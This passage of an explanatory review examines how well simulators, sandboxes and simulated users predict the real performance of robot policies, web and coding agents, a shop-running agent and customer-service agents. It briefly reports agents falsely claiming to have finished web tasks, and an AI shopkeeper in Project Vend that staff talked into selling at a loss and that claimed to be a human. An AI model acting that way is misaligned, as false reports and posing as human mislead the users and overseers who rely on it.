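They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the researcher finds every other policy that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest difference in real-world success among those pairs. A policy with no such pairs scores zero. The MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, so lower is better.

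Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 70, 50 and 45 per cent of real trials and in 60, 30 and 40 per cent of simulated ones. Simulation wrongly ranks C above B, and their real success rates differ by 5 percentage points, or 0.05. B and C therefore each contribute 0.05 and A contributes zero, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033. If B had succeeded in 65 per cent of real trials, the same ranking error would have given an MMRV of about 0.133.

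Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials on real robots, with counterparts in simulation. They tested six policies on Google's robot: three versions of RT-1 saved at different stages of training, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. They tested three policies on the WidowX arm.

| Task | Policies | Real trials per policy | *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: pick up a drink can | 6 | 75 | 0.976 | 0.031 |
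| Google: move one object near another | 6 | 60 | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Google: open or close a drawer | 6 | 54 | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Google: open a drawer, put an apple in | 6 | 27 | 0.969 | 0.000 |
| WidowX: put a spoon on a towel | 3 | 24 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| WidowX: put a carrot on a plate | 3 | 24 | 0.575 | 0.111 |
| WidowX: stack two blocks | 3 | 24 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| WidowX: put an aubergine in a basket | 3 | 24 | 0.990 | 0.000 |

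In the drawer tests, operators stopped the least-trained version of RT-1 after two real attempts because it might have damaged the robot, and Li and colleagues recorded an assumed success rate of zero.

The perfect correlation for stacking blocks means very little. Two of the three policies failed every trial in both settings, and the third succeeded in 3 of its 24 real trials. Any simulator in which only the third policy succeeded would have produced a correlation of 1.

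The results for Google's robot are more persuasive, especially compared with those from testing without a simulator, where developers compare the movements a policy proposes with those in recorded demonstrations. Over the first three Google tasks, this comparison had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success, against 0.92 for SIMPLER. One likely reason is that a real robot must continue from the wrong position after a small error, which a fixed recording never tests, so a useful test of these policies apparently has to respond to what they do.

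### Telling close competitors apart

The can task had one of the highest correlations, yet simulation put the three best policies in exactly the reverse order.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
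| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

Among the top three policies, the correlation is −0.93 and the MMRV is 0.063. Adding the three weaker policies raises the correlation to 0.976 and halves the MMRV. The correlation across all six is high mainly because simulation separates policies that usually succeed from those that usually fail, much as pooling novice and trained tank crews raised the correlation between simulator and live fire.

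Whether this matters depends on the decision. A buyer who chose the policy that scored highest in simulation would have lost about 7 percentage points in real-world success rate, a small loss consistent with a low MMRV. A developer would learn little from simulation about whether a recent change had improved a policy by 5 points.

It is also uncertain which version is better on the real robot. With 75 trials each, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points in favour of the partly trained RT-1 to 3 points in favour of the fully trained one. Confirming a difference of the observed size would take about 350 real trials of each. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the simulated and real results. The partly trained version did 7 points better than the other in real trials and 15 points worse in simulation. If the trials were independent, that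 swing of 21 points is about three and a half standard errors. The simulator seems to have lowered one version's performance more than the other's.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that its correlations became steadier as the number of simulated episodes grew, with the lowest at 0.897. Extra simulated trials reduce the effect of chance on simulated scores, but not on real ones, and they do not correct a simulator that favours one policy.

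### Scanned scenes and shared real tests

SIMPLER's pasted background works only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead converts a few minutes of video of each real scene into a model made of many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The simulator can show this model from any angle, while a physics engine calculates how objects move. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

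In the published version, Jain and colleagues compared five policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy in each scene. The average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.83. They also tried LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with hand-built scenes. It was too easy to distinguish the policies, nearly all of which scored 90 to 95 per cent there even though they ranged from poor to good on real robots.

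Six scenes are also a small sample of the real world. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) offers a broader criterion. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven policies in pairs on real robots, in more than 600 episodes, without a fixed set of tasks or places. This is closer to Brunswik's sampling of real situations than a few scenes in one laboratory. PolaRiS scores correlated 0.98 with RoboArena's, but across only four policies, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.33. PolaRiS also covers only rigid objects, which are a small part of what RoboArena tests.

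Before the simulated test in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on a mixture of real data and about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. Without this training, the correlation between simulated and real performance was too low to rank the policies accurately. An examiner might likewise let a pilot get used to a simulator before a check. But the training also changes the policy, so the one tested in simulation is no longer quite the one on the real robot. Too much training also made the correlation worse.

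*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) questions whether simulations should try to replicate reality closely at all, because even small differences can mislead a developer who keeps adjusting a policy to raise its simulated score. Its alternative is to test a single task in many computer-generated scenes, so that fitting a policy to the quirks of one scene brings little benefit. Examiners have long faced the same choice between a few realistic cases and many simpler ones.

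Some newer simulators learn from video to predict the next camera image instead of using a physics engine. Jain and colleagues tested one that often produced impossible images when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.23. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real performance for four types of policy on four tasks. However, its trials began from arrangements similar to those in the simulator's training data, and it included partly trained versions of the policies, which widened the range of quality. Both choices make agreement easier.

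### Weight, friction and success rates

Errors in a simulator's physics often change how well every policy does without changing which does best. Li and colleagues varied the weight of the simulated can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper eightfold. Success rates moved by up to 15 per cent, but the correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. The arm's response to commands mattered more. When they used joint settings that tracked the real arm about three times less accurately, the MMRV on the can task rose from 0.031 to 0.100. Jain and colleagues randomised weight, friction and joint settings together, by 10 to 20 per cent. All the policies did worse, but the correlation remained at least 0.76.

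Object weight matters more when the goal is to estimate the actual success rate. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), one policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to push away. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, but this advice does not carry over to other simulators. SIMPLER's scores were mostly too low, and those in *SimFoundry* (2026) were far too low.

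| Stacking dishes in SimFoundry | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The MMRV here is zero because no worse policy scored above a better one in simulation. But two policies that both succeeded every time on the real robot differed by 30 points in simulation.

Safety tests have the same limitation. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in 12 combinations of policy, scene and condition, with 30 trials of each in simulation and 30 on real hardware. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation. Simulation indicated which policies were safer but not how unsafe they were. Even the ranking is less certain than these correlations suggest, because they combine results from different policies and scenes. If one scene is harder than the other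 both in simulation and on hardware, that alone produces a positive correlation.

On precision tasks, simulated results can differ from real ones in rank order as well as in level. *X2Real* (2026) tested a single policy on many tasks, so it compared tasks rather than policies. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were added. In one of these, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70 per cent of real trials and no simulated ones. On general tasks the policy could miss and try again, which hid small errors in the simulator, but precision tasks often don't allow a second attempt.

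### Appearance to a policy and to a person

A trained person can often overlook how crude a picture is. Soldiers learned to operate a missile panel from a line drawing, partly because they already knew what a switch was. A vision-based robot policy, by contrast, starts from the colour of each pixel. If the robot's arm was always grey in the training images, the policy may never have learned that the arm's colour is irrelevant to picking up a can.

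Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29 per cent of trials with one set of colours copied from the real arm. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's colours. To check whether the same was true of the real arm, Li and colleagues covered it in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 per cent to zero, and RT-1-X's from 76 to 52 per cent. Octo-Base had the larger proportional loss, as the simulation had suggested, but the two losses were similar in percentage points.

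Matching only part of a simulated scene to photographs can also be worse than matching none of it. On the drawer tasks, matching the background, drawer and arm lowered the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.050, but matching only the background and drawer raised it to 0.142. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of a scene harms the policies' performance. The comparison included only three policies, so a change in the order of one pair could account for much of the difference.

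In a 2025 preprint, Jain and colleagues tried to separate the visual gap between simulation and reality from the physical gap, using one policy and three tasks. In one test, the policy saw real images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements, and performance did not drop. In the other, it saw simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's movements, and performance fell by about 25 per cent. They concluded that appearance was the main problem. But the first test used real objects and the second simulated ones, so errors in simulating how objects slide and tip could have caused part of the drop.

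The benefit of practice in PolaRiS is further evidence that unfamiliar images were a large part of the problem. After the policies practiced in scenes of the same visual quality, their scores correlated reasonably well with real performance even without surface textures, though the scanned scenes still gave the best correlation.

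## Software agents tested in sandboxes and in real settings

A software agent is a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. Researchers can run the same agent in a sandbox and on the real system, much as they run one robot policy in a simulator and on a real arm. But they often change the tasks, the scoring or the model along with the setting, so it is hard to tell which differences in the results are due to the sandbox.

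### What a sandbox copies and what it leaves out

To test an agent that will book hotel rooms for a company's staff, a developer might build a copy of a booking site, fill it with invented hotels, and check after each run whether the right booking is in the database. The copy may look just like the original but still differ from it in several ways.

| Feature | In a typical sandbox | In real use |
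|---|---|---|
| Interface | A stable copy of a few sites or programs | Redesigns, pop-ups and checks that block automated visitors |
| Tool responses | Prompt and in the expected format | Errors, refusals and missing pages |
| Timing | Nothing changes while the agent works | Rooms sell out and sessions expire |
| Other actors | None, or scripted ones | Customers, colleagues and opponents who react |
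| Data | Frozen | Prices and facts change daily |
| Consequences | The developer resets everything | Payments and messages are hard to undo |
| Scoring rule | An automatic check of the result | A person decides whether the work is usable |

The interface mostly affects physical fidelity, while tool responses and timing affect functional fidelity. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a taxonomy of test environments, reports that agent sandboxes usually fall short in representing consequences, and tend to leave out effects on privacy, security, identity and legal position.

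The scoring rule is separate from the simulated world, so even a perfect copy of the booking site would give misleading scores if the rule ignored whether the hotel was in the right city. Groeger and Murphy's driving simulators had a similar problem because they scored different things from the road assessor.

### Websites

Developers test web agents on saved pages, on working copies of websites, or on the live web. Saved pages are the most restrictive, because an agent can only follow the path that a human recorded. They also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 650 tasks checked from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of saved pages, 47 per cent were no longer valid or had an outdated solution.

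Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They ran six agents on it, and at least two people judged each run.

| Agent | Success on live websites |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

The developers of Operator and Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90 per cent on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites and differs mainly in its tasks and grader, so the difference in success rates is not evidence of a gap between sandbox and reality.

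WebVoyager's tasks were easier than those in the new benchmark. They cover only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of them. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22 of 100 from the new benchmark.

Lenient grading also contributed, though a rough calculation suggests that it was not the main cause. WebVoyager's automatic grader often marked runs as successful when the agent had falsely reported finishing the task. On the new benchmark, the grader's verdicts matched those of human judges on 71.3 per cent of Browser Use's runs. Even if every mismatch was a failure marked as a success, these errors would have raised the agent's score only from 30 to 59 per cent. If the grader was about as accurate on WebVoyager's own tasks, easier tasks must account for most of the remaining 30 points.

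The old WebVoyager scores also made Operator and Browser Use look equally good, yet Operator succeeded twice as often on the harder tasks. Even within one benchmark, the ranking of agents can depend on the mix of tasks. On the 83 tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4 per cent of the time and Operator 83.1 per cent. On the other 217, the published totals imply about 43 per cent for Claude and 53 per cent for Operator. The difference on the easy tasks is only six tasks and could be due to chance, but a benchmark made up of such tasks would have ranked the weaker agent first.

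For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues excluded websites with strong bot protection, gave each agent the address of the starting site, and told it not to use Google. These choices isolate the skill of navigating a website, but someone using an agent at home would encounter the excluded sites and have no reason to forbid a search.

Later scores on the same tasks varied with the scaffold, the program that shows a model each page and carries out its clicks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations with 12 models and two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, succeeded on 42.3 per cent of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7 per cent with SeeAct and 40.0 per cent with Browser-Use, at more than six times the cost. Changing the scaffold therefore removed more than half of GPT-5's lead, but the change was only ten tasks out of 300, which chance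 could explain. The best score is also well below the 61.3 per cent of Operator, an older product, but the model and the scaffold both differ, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the scoring rule by grading the same runs under two different rules. Xue and colleagues reprint results of this kind from Lù and colleagues for WebArena, a sandbox of working copies of websites.

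| Model | Success according to people | Success according to WebArena's automatic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules were too strict, and they underrated the better models most. Claude led Qwen by 22 points when people judged the runs but by only 1 point under the rules. GPT-4o and Qwen also swapped ranks, though the percentages suggest only about 78 runs per model, so the gap between them under the rules is three runs. The website copies may have been quite adequate, since the scores were misleading even with the copies unchanged.

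To isolate the effect of what a copied website leaves out, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks on both the copy and the original, with the same human judges. If the scores differed, researchers could check the recorded runs to see whether pop-ups, changed pages or slow responses were responsible.

### Code

The best evidence about software agents comes from programming, because researchers can hold the work constant. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software and developers later fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). Tests then check that the patch solves the problem and that everything else still works.

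In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch before deciding whether to merge it into the main code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. (PRs, or pull requests, are patches submitted for review.) The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches.

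Maintainers do not always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them, which might not be true if AI code has a recognisable style.

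The missing feature is clearly the scoring rule, because both scores are for the same patches. Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not check. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, so the tests also missed functional errors.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

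| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first under both rules. GPT-5 fell from second to joint last, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The exact order is uncertain because the benchmark's tasks are too similar in length to give precise horizons. But only three patches had separated the top three models on the tests. Like the two web agents that both scored near 90 per cent, these models had similar scores on a test that did not measure how they differed.

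Subtracting the same number of points from every test score would not correct the scores, because the gap differed between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest patches, so part of this variation may come from how strict each maintainer is.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem. Because the sample was small, the true share of such problems could plausibly be as high as 19 per cent, and METR did not choose the sample at random. Adjusting for the observed rate hardly changed the results.

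The maintainers' review was partly a simulation. Their decisions had no effect on the projects, the problems were old, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. A trial in which agents revised their work after each review would measure their usefulness better, and it might narrow the gap considerably, because instructions about style are easy to follow once given.

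### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a simulated vending machine business for an agent to manage. Each part of the job is simple, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can keep working sensibly for a long time. Agents often performed worse as a run went on.

Andon Labs, the safety company behind the benchmark, also helped set up a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran this small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for products and emailed Andon Labs when it needed someone to fill the shelves. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit and never let its balance fall below zero. Customers could talk to the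 agent on Slack, the office's messaging service.

The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, staff persuaded the agent to sell products at a substantial loss, including tungsten cubes. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The simulation had given some warning that an agent could become erratic over a long run, but less warning that it could lose money when customers bargained. Handling repeated requests for a discount takes a different ability from reordering stock on time. However, Anthropic's staff were unusual customers, because they knew they were dealing with an experimental AI and some enjoyed misleading it. Under Brunswik's criterion of representative sampling, it matters how often such customers visit an ordinary shop.

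This is at best a near-paired comparison. The tasks, customers and setting all changed together, and there was only one real shop with one agent, so the comparison cannot show whether the benchmark ranks models correctly.

In the second phase of the project, Anthropic upgraded the model and made other changes to the shop at the same time, including adding a second agent that acted as chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, direct discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Either the better model or the new supervision could have produced this improvement. To find out which mattered, Anthropic would have had to run the new model in the old set-up, or the old model in the new one.

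Newer benchmarks simulate larger businesses or longer periods. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests with online stores, a supermarket, and up to four shops that share a warehouse. Vending-Bench 2 extends the original Vending-Bench to a simulated year. A longer or larger simulation gives an agent more chances to fail, but simulated customers may still be easier to deal with than real ones.

*AutoVend* also points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 in a simulation without bargaining. In a real shop, it earns the same $1,000 from ordinary trading but gives away $1,200 in discounts, losing $200 overall. Separate records of trading income and discounts would show that the simulation measured trading skill correctly but did not test resistance to bargaining. The final balances alone would make the simulation look useless. With the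 separate records, a developer could add persistent customers to the simulation instead of replacing it, though it may be unclear how realistic those customers are.

### Computer networks

Security researchers test agents on practice networks, often called cyber ranges, because attacks on real ones could do serious damage. Often the most important thing these networks lack is a defender who reacts. Without one, a test can show whether an agent can break in, but not whether someone would have noticed and stopped it. A successful attack on an undefended network is therefore weak evidence that the agent would succeed against a well-guarded company.

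In tests of defensive agents, by contrast, the attacker may be too predictable. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice network of 13 machines in which the simulated attacker has only two strategies. It either heads straight for the most important server or tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defensive agent can do well by learning these two patterns, but a human attacker would change tactics when one stopped working.

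McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on security agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They looked for 11 common flaws in how researchers build, train and test such agents. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. In about a third of the papers, the simulated task represented the real security problem incorrectly or with minor errors. The reward can also be flawed. For example, a defensive agent might earn a high score by locking every account, which would block legitimate users as well as intruders.

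This review shows that weak simulations are common in the field, but it includes no test of the same agents on both a practice network and a live one, so it cannot show how far their scores would fall on the live network or whether their ranking would change. Most of the agents learned inside the simulation, whereas an LLM agent arrives already trained. The flaws in training therefore may not carry over to LLM agents, but a missing opponent or a badly chosen score would mislead an examiner about either kind.

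Researchers use SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments, to test software that detects attacks. Although the equipment is real, Singh and colleagues rate good results there as only weak evidence that the software would protect another plant, because that plant may have a different layout and different ways for attackers to get in.

### Matching the test to the claim

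A common objection to sandboxes is that they lack ecological validity, meaning that their results may not hold under everyday conditions. The evidence from shops and networks gives this objection some support. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that the right environment depends on what the tester wants to claim.

Comparisons of software agents can support three kinds of claim. A developer might want to know which of two models is better, so both should have the same scaffold, tools, data and budget. A buyer might want to know which complete product is better, so each product should keep its own scaffold. The third claim is that a result holds when conditions change, which requires testing the same agent under several conditions chosen in advance. If two models score 62 and 58 on a benchmark, the scores could support any of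 these claims or none, depending on what the tester held constant.

Live tests make it difficult to compare agents with each other. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents questions that they must answer by searching the web. An agent tested in March may find a page that has disappeared by the time another agent is tested in June. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the changing web. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings in one under the same airflow, but the measurements do not guarantee how either wing will perform in untested conditions.

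Zhu and colleagues therefore treat controlled and live tests as complementary. Testers can also make live tests fairer, for instance by running competing agents in pairs at the same time and repeating the runs, so that both agents in a pair encounter roughly the same web content.

This reply is convincing but limited. A developer who claims only that one model beat another in a particular sandbox has not exaggerated. But most buyers want an agent for real use, and they can't learn from this narrow claim how it will perform outside the sandbox, so somebody still has to find out whether the result carries over.

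Zhu and colleagues also suggest that when maintainers release a new version of a benchmark, they run a few of the same agents on both the old and new versions. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking is stable, readers can treat the versions as one linked series. Testers could use the same method to link a sandbox to live use. Existing evidence suggests that many sandboxes would fail this check, at least under their current scoring rules. Changing the grader alone shifted WebArena scores by 4 to 24 points.

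### What evidence of transfer would look like

Singh and colleagues list 15 properties that an examiner should check before drawing a conclusion from a sandbox, such as how realistic its timing is and whether others can repeat the experiment. They grade each property as strong, moderate, weak or absent for that conclusion. The conclusion's grade can be no higher than that of the weakest property it depends on.

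One of their examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, a similar environment with simulated tools. If the records are complete and the experiment is easy to repeat, both of those properties get a strong grade. But if the developer claims that the agent is safe to use with real accounts, nothing in the test shows that the permission system would stop it from misusing them. That property is absent, so support for the whole claim is absent too. The developer can claim only that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

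The rule is deliberately cautious, and it discards some information. A sandbox that provides no evidence about permissions may still show that one agent is much more capable than another. The grades also rest on the judgement of Singh and colleagues. The rule is mainly useful for showing where more testing would help. For example, a few hundred runs with the real permission system might improve the grade for safety with real accounts, but ten thousand more runs in WebArena would not.

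One of the 15 properties is evidence of transfer, which Singh and colleagues define as a measured correspondence between sandbox and deployment results. Researchers obtain it by comparing success rates, rankings, agents' steps and safety incidents in both settings, and stating how uncertain the comparison is. Singh and colleagues warn against "Simulation success treated as deployment proof". None of the sandbox types they graded had strong evidence of transfer, though they mainly graded sandboxes for physical systems such as robots and vehicles.

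METR's study supplies part of this evidence for coding, because it compares success rates and rankings on the same patches and reports the uncertainty. It does not cover what happens after a project merges a patch. In Project Vend, the agent's actions had real consequences and were recorded, but there were no matched runs in the simulation.

A full transfer study would need more agents and more trials than most existing studies have used. Researchers would need about 390 separate trials in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 60 per cent in the sandbox to 50 per cent in live use. Using the same tasks in both settings would usually reduce that number. Comparing rankings also requires many agents. If six agents' sandbox and live scores correlated at 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

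Safety is harder to establish than success because the worst mistakes may be rare, and even a large trial can miss them. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in every 200 tasks has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 live trials without making that mistake. If a company then gave it 10,000 tasks a day, it would delete the wrong file about 50 times a day. Testers can limit the damage during a trial by giving the agent an account with a small balance or having a person approve each payment, but these precautions make the trial less like unsupervised use.

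## Simulated users compared with real people

A sandbox for a customer-service agent needs customers as well as a copy of the company's database. Developers usually have another language model play the customers, because people are expensive to recruit and would not behave the same way twice. Like an actor playing a standardized patient, the model gets a private description of the customer and the request, then chats with the agent.

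Whoever plays the customer also determines how hard the agent's job is. The agent does different work when it has to ask for an order number, sort out a muddled request or calm someone down than when a polite customer supplies everything in the first message. The simulated user's behaviour is therefore a large part of the test's psychological fidelity. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls a simulated patient part of the measurement instrument, because its replies determine what evidence an interviewer can get and how much effort that takes.

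*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. One agent, GPT-5.5, attempted the same 375 tasks with each of seven models playing the customer. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent, depending on the simulator. Each pairing had only one run per task, but chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 6 points or less.

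### People in place of the simulator

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. Each task describes a customer who wants something from an airline or an online shop, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the agent has a database and a set of company policies to follow. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the right state and 0 if it does not.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers, while keeping the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the scoring the same. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and each participant then rated the agent in a survey.

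The User-Sim Index summarises how closely each model resembled the people, and is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. The three groups of people were also compared with each other to see how high a very good simulator could score.

| Part of the index | What it compares | Agreement between people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
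| Information pattern | How much customers reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds, at five levels of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | Survey ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
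| **Index** | | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

For each behaviour in the first four rows, the score is twice the smaller of the two rates (simulated and human), divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people used them in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

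DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of its shortfall, and style may not deserve that much weight. An examiner mainly wants the agent to succeed as often with the simulator as it would with people. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people as closely as the groups of people matched each other, although its index was near the bottom.

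Across all 31 simulators, the average of the four behavioural scores correlates only weakly with the error in the agent's success rate (−0.15, by a rough calculation from the published scores). Most of the errors are similar in size and imprecisely measured, which would weaken any correlation. Still, simulators that behave more like people in these respects do not clearly predict the agent's success rate more accurately.

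### How the simulated customers behaved

The simulators were wordier, more polite and more uniform than people. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, later had to correct the name, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns.

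Simulators also tended to give complete information early. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and lessons with an AI assistant. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. However, the two groups did not always use the same assistant models.

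Jain and Sandhu found that simulated customers most often broke their instructions by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. But among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information. A developer looking only at success rates would not notice that the agent had skipped part of the job.

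This could also hide differences between agents. Suppose one agent is good at finding out what a customer has left out and another is not. Both might succeed 75 per cent of the time with simulated customers who leave nothing out, but with real customers the first might fall to 70 per cent and the second to 50.

When the agent made mistakes, simulators seldom pushed back as people did. In an airline task, a participant whose agent had twice found the wrong booking told it so. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, said it was unsure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to one that did not match the trip. GPT-4o also changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of messages, against 8.4 per cent for people. These figures are only a rough measure of how customers respond to errors, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases whether or not the agent had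 just made a mistake.

### Success rates, ratings and rewards

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues describe such simulators as an "easy mode". The agent's success rate was below the human figure with all four models trained to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

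Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely, overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a scale spanning 2 points, and willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-option scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic reward also agreed only weakly with people's judgement. People judged the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that earned one. The association between reward and judgement was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities were almost the same whether or not the agent earned the reward.

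People are sometimes worse judges than the automatic check. The check can detect whether the agent refunded the right item, but a customer who reads that a refund is on its way cannot. However, the check has known errors, and it scores a correct refusal the same as a completed request. A company that wants both accurate records and satisfied customers would need to measure the two separately.

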